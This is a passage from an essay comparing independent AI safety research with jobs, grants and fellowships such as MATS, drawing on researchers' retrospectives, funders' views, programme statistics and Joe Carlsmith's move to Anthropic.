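Bailey and Bloom eventually found an arrangement that worked, in which Bailey took over small engineering tasks. To illustrate why, Bailey supposes that Bloom was five times as productive as he was at research and twice as productive at engineering. Bailey would then need two hours to do an hour of Bloom's engineering, but this would free Bloom to do an hour of research that would take Bailey five. Bailey was later hired by the British government's AI safety task force, which became UK AISI. His case supports Hobbhahn's advice to find collaborators, but it also suggests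 that a mentor is of limited help to someone doing the wrong kind of work.

One person who had considered independent research on AI strategy and governance instead joined the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and was about 60% sure this was the right choice. The job provided regular feedback from capable colleagues, private healthcare during a long recovery from concussion, and a manager who stepped in when a project was causing a lot of anxiety. These benefits seem real, but because the job was organizing events, it is weak evidence about whether this person would have done better research as an employee. They also said their earlier independent projects helped them get the job.

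Being surrounded by colleagues can also cause problems. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes a summer residency at Constellation, a workplace shared by staff from many AI safety organizations. Some residents burned out or felt isolated, and those who also lived with people in the field found it hard to stop thinking about work. The article cites a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety and other causes, in which 68% had difficulty switching off and 59% reported burnout. The sample was small and self-selected, and the figures don't separate employees from independent researchers.

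### Trying to contribute to governance alone

Most of these accounts are about technical research, but in *So You Want to Contribute to AI Governance Research*, Anaeli V. (2026) describes following common advice to stop applying for jobs, find a project that needs doing and start on it. The project is supposed to be useful in itself and to build skills, contacts and a portfolio.

Anaeli V. tried working independently in AI governance and biosecurity and had difficulty learning what work anyone needed. Organizations may know which questions are open, but an outsider can't easily see which ones someone is already working on. Anaeli V. proposes that fellowships keep a current summary of open questions and introduce rejected applicants to one another. Both would take fairly few resources, and the fellowships already have the applicants' names.

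### Who doesn't write these accounts

All of these people chose to write about their experience, so those who left quietly are missing. A reader thanked Bailey for describing his mistakes because people otherwise see only the successful papers, and Bailey replied that this was his main reason for writing. He had planned to leave the field if he couldn't get a job and was refused funding twice. Under that rule, Möhn would have left too. Contented employees may also be underrepresented, since an uneventful job gives them little reason to write a retrospective.

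The researchers' accounts are more reliable about what happened than about why. Two weeks after announcing that he was leaving, Möhn decided his biggest mistake had been to seek results and jobs before studying machine learning. In December 2020 he thought doing projects might have been fine if he had stuck to one area, perhaps programming languages, which already interested him. In May 2021 he added that he should have kept building relationships with researchers in that area. Each explanation is plausible, but he can't check what would have happened if he had spent those four years differently.

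In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a philosophy graduate who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours describes a failed switch, and similarly tells readers to look for a good survey of people who have tried rather than base a decision on this one story. Such surveys are hard to find because programmes can count the people they bring into AI safety much more easily than they can find out what happened to them afterwards.

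## Where the advice and the researchers' accounts agree and disagree

80,000 Hours and the independent researchers largely agree that beginners who work alone get too little feedback and have to supply their own structure. After a few months of independent work, one researcher in London wrote on LessWrong that it was a great way to build some skills, but that it was hard to know whether to stick with an idea or try another. A second researcher, who had given up income to work on alignment full-time, expected to be much more effective in a group that could share the routine coding and point out mistakes.

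The London researcher had also nearly gotten a job at local organizations, including DeepMind. Knowing that beginners need colleagues doesn't much help someone in that position, and it doesn't settle whether experienced researchers need an employer.

### Whether people do better research in an organization

Adam Gleave, a Long-Term Future Fund manager who later reviewed 80,000 Hours' article on technical research, made the case for organizations in a public Q&A in December 2020. He saw huge advantages in the structure and mentorship they can provide. He was happy to fund people who didn't quite meet employers' standards but probably would within a few years. He was hesitant about a large share of the field working independently in the long term, and if organizations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster. He said he would love to be proved wrong, and that flourishing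 communities of independent researchers might change his mind.

Linda Linsefors replied that the founders of the existing AI safety organizations had no AI safety mentors, and that independent researchers now have more support than those founders did. The founders' example shows that people can succeed without a mentor, but not how often they do, because nobody has counted the people who tried at the same time and founded nothing.

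The Long-Term Future Fund's managers supported many independent researchers despite these doubts. Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, said in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* (2021) that the managers often thought such grants were a great use of money, and that he believed their highest-rated grant ever had gone to independent research. He said they wanted to avoid paying people to work alone when those people might do much better in an organization. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, expected many great things from independent research but thought it was a trap for certain people, who would waste their abilities and might have a bad time.

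A forum user called xccf objected that applicants know far more than a busy grantmaker about their own psychology, their research interests and how well they would fit into particular organizations. This seems right but incomplete. The researchers who got stuck had mostly misjudged how they would cope without a manager, and a grantmaker who has watched dozens of people try may be better able to predict that.

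xccf also cited a review of early grants as evidence that independent researchers had outperformed organizations. In that review, Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had become of 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them. He judged that 11 had gone as well as expected or better and six had fallen short or failed, and he found very little information on the other six. His published results don't separate individuals from organizations, so they can't support xccf's claim. They do offer a different lesson. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to fare significantly better, which favors people who, like Steven Byrnes, start in their spare time and apply later.

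A LessWrong commenter gave the most favorable judgment of independent research, in reply to the common belief that most people do worse alignment research alone. The commenter thought most of the best work came from independent researchers and very small organizations. They accepted that many people who work alone never make progress and that organizations get more reliable output from the people they hire. But they considered much of that output harmful, because researchers who get stuck on hard problems end up doing ordinary machine learning engineering.

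This reply counts Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, as teams of three or four people, among the independents. Their staff had an employer and colleagues, so the reply is a better argument for small groups than for working alone.

It is also compatible with the belief it was meant to rebut. Suppose ten people work alone, and nine produce nothing useful while the tenth produces research worth 20 points. Ten employees produce research worth one point each. Nine of the independents have done worse than every employee, but together the independents have produced twice as much, so a funder might reasonably prefer to back them. An individual who cared only about the expected value of the research might also choose to work alone, since a one-in-ten chance of 20 points has an expected value of two. But the individual also has to pay rent, and nine of these ten people finish the year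 with little to show an employer.

The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. That would be hard because organizations choose whom they hire. If their researchers do better work, it may be partly because those people would have done well anywhere.

### Too few places

An employee of FAR AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, shared 80,000 Hours' doubts about unsupervised research but objected to the usual alternative. The employee said that 80,000 Hours and most training programmes encourage people to build skills and then apply to a big organization such as DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI, although these organizations can take only a few people a year. People who are rejected but want to stay in the field then become independent researchers by default.

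The comment is a few years old, but places are still scarce. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that its summer 2026 programme received 2,203 applications and made 126 offers, or 5.7%. Language models scored the applications, and this stage removed 1,187 people. For empirical research, research skills made up half of the score, and experience in a distant field counted for 60% of its value. Someone who has never done relevant research is therefore at a disadvantage when applying to a programme that could teach it.

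Fellows do well afterwards, by the programmes' own figures. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. Anthropic reports that more than 35% of its past fellows joined the company full-time. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Alumni who are doing well were probably more likely to answer. Both programmes also choose people with good prospects, so the figures can't measure how much the fellowships improved those prospects.

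Fellows also face a lot of competition from one another. One estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026. An older estimate is that most safety organizations can grow by only 10% to 30% a year while mentoring new staff adequately. Even at 30%, organizations would need almost 7,000 existing staff to create 2,000 new posts. The comparison is crude, because some fellows will return to a degree and some posts will open when people leave, but it suggests many fellows won't find a job quickly.

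MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and its findings support 80,000 Hours' view that a shortage of supervisors makes these jobs hard to get. MATS also found that AI was raising the standard for human researchers. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers say they most need people who can lead work independently and have proved it through years of experience or a few impressive projects.

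In February 2026 a forum user called Nicolae complained that "we need more people" misrepresents a field with a handful of elite roles. Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, replied in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that applicants with great credentials often lack the specific skills or background knowledge a role requires. He added that needing more people to work on a problem doesn't mean organizations have the capacity to manage them. His explanation is plausible, but he largely concedes the complaint, since a field can need more researchers without having places for them.

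Saying that a job is better than a grant doesn't much help someone whom every organization has rejected, because that person is choosing between a grant and something else, perhaps an unrelated job, a degree or more study at home. A grant can be better than all of these even if it is worse than a job at an organization. The rejections are also only weak evidence that the applicant would do poor research because, as Linsefors told the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, entry-level jobs are very competitive. Asya Bergal, one of the managers, agreed, and gave this as a reason she was excited about funding independent work.

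Gleave said another reason for grants is that a funder can take a chance on an unproven person and simply not renew the grant if the person doesn't work out. Employers avoid risky hires because dismissing people damages morale and probation takes up supervisors' time.

80,000 Hours' ranking still matters to people without an offer, because it affects how they should use a grant. They can keep applying for jobs during the grant and choose work that employers can judge. The FAR AI employee warned that a couple of years of independent research with no good output looks bad on a CV, whereas even a mediocre PhD ends with a title. But MATS recommends self-directed research and published blog posts as preparation for applying. Independent research therefore helps an applicant if it produces finished projects, and probably doesn't otherwise.

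### Freedom, influence and harm

Independent researchers can work on a question that no organization has chosen to study, if they can find funding. In *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, the Long-Term Future Fund argued that the field needed funders who would assess early-stage researchers outside major institutions, support strange but promising projects and remain independent of the AI companies. The fund has since closed. A LessWrong commenter had worried that without such funding, people would be more inclined to join AI companies even when that wasn't their best option.

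In return, a company can offer influence over models that people use. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was giving up a research job he loved to help write the specification of how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He thought this document could affect several serious risks, including misuse by people seeking power, and that he was especially well placed to improve it. After years of writing about AI development from a distance, he also wanted to see how his ideas would work in practice and to work with the people most likely to apply them.

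Carlsmith wasn't sure that joining Anthropic was the right decision. He thought the company was probably good for the world on balance, since it could do safety research on leading models and support sensible regulation, but he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He didn't think his choice depended entirely on Anthropic's overall effect, because someone can do good work at a harmful institution. He accepted that Anthropic already employed a worryingly large share of the people who care about AI safety, and that he would add to it by joining.

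He also negotiated over his freedom to speak. Anthropic would have to approve what he published about his work there, but he could write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He recognized that informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time might still restrict him, and said that being unable to write freely would be a strong reason to leave. The salary and shares might also affect his judgment, so he planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably quit. In the same essay, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits and said that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

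This is a good case for Carlsmith's move, but much of it depends on his circumstances. He had already published his main views and had a specific task in mind that he couldn't do as well elsewhere. A newcomer who joins a company to learn has less bargaining power and fewer settled opinions to protect.

Critics doubt that people inside AI companies can stay independent enough. Connor Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and wants humanists to lead instead. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum says one tie is financial. Some effective altruists who joined AI companies became wealthy when the companies did, and they now donate to organizations, including the ones that oversee those companies.

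If that is right, the problem partly affects independent researchers too. Their personal grants may come from the same donors, and those who hope to work at Anthropic one day may hesitate to criticize it. But they don't need a company's permission to publish, own company shares only if they buy them, and can change direction without persuading a manager.

The LessWrong commenter who defended independent research described a promising researcher who had joined an AI company and was writing a document to persuade colleagues about which research mattered. The commenter thought this was better than making AI more capable, but less valuable than the researcher's earlier research. Carlsmith might see the same document as a good use of an insider's position. They disagree mostly about whether insiders can change what companies do, and one researcher's career is unlikely to settle that.

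Many people don't have to choose between independent research and joining an organization. At Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith had years to work out his views on AI, colleagues to argue with, and an employer that tolerated his independent writing. He considered this an even better version of the philosophical career he had imagined as a graduate student.

### Pay, theory and experiments

A grant usually pays less than a job. In the summer of 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank, advertised for research fellows on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*. It offered £84,000 to £103,500 in London or $134,500 to $170,000 in Washington, with considerable freedom for fellows to set their own agenda. The bottom of the American range is more than twice the average BlueDot Career Transition Grant of about $63,000. But these jobs are for people who can already supervise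 junior researchers, so the comparison exaggerates how much pay a beginner gives up by taking a grant.

Fellowships are a fairer comparison, and some pay very well. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists a stipend of $3,850 a week for four months, or about $67,000. That is slightly more than the average BlueDot grant.

Independent researchers also have to arrange their own taxes and insurance. Gavin Taylor told the Long-Term Future Fund's managers about virtual research institutes, which administer academic grants for people who otherwise work alone, and which can formally employ them. These institutes may help with healthcare or welfare benefits, and they give researchers access to some public funding that individuals can't apply for. But when Byrnes worked out the costs for himself in the United States, he found he would have kept less of his money by joining one.

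The type of research matters at least as much as the salary. Theorists mostly need time and people to talk to. A LessWrong commenter agreed with Wentworth that unsettled fields suit independent researchers and pointed to Einstein, who published his famous 1905 papers outside a university, though he is a poor guide to what most people can do.

Experiments can be far more expensive. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for computing. At that rate, computing alone would use up the Transformative AI Fund's largest grant, $150,000, in ten months. But Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public services that outsiders can also pay for, so an independent researcher could run many of the same experiments on a smaller scale for less. Outsiders can't buy access to a company's unreleased models or its training process, so researchers who need these will have to work with the company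 in some form.

### A fellowship, a grant and no job offer

Suppose a software engineer wants to study how to detect deception in AI models. She has an offer from MATS on the summer 2026 terms and a one-year grant of $63,000, but no job offer. Her proposed mentor works on a closely related question.

80,000 Hours' reasons favor the MATS fellowship, because she would get regular feedback from someone who knows the subject. Marius Hobbhahn's reasons also favor it, because her interests overlap with the programme's. MATS pays slightly more than the grant, at $15,000 for 12 weeks compared with about $14,500, and also provides housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. About three-quarters of fellows continue for another six to 12 months, so she has roughly a one-in-four chance of needing another income after 12 weeks.

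She could reduce that risk by asking the funder to delay her grant. In the thread that Vollmer started, Evan Hubinger, who assessed applications for the Long-Term Future Fund, said he had no problem with funding a project six to 12 months in advance. Another funder might refuse, but she loses little by asking.

The case for the grant would be stronger if she had spent two years developing her own theory, several good researchers were reading her drafts, and the mentor wanted her to put the theory aside. She would already have some of the feedback that a fellowship provides, and taking the fellowship would mean giving up work that no organization was likely to take over. The arguments of Wentworth and the LessWrong commenter apply best in this situation. Vollmer's worry about people who would do better in an organization would carry less weight, because no organization had offered her a job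 doing this work.

If the fellowship were at an AI company, she would also have to decide whether she was willing to work there, because many fellows stay. Carlsmith's reasons wouldn't easily apply to her, since she has no specialist role lined up.

If MATS had rejected her, as it does most applicants, she would be choosing between the grant and staying in her present job, perhaps with one day a week for research. A year's funding would then be worth considering, even on 80,000 Hours' view of independent work, if she could find someone to comment on her research. She could ask a senior researcher to read her plan before she resigned, and start applying for the next round of fellowships early in the grant year.
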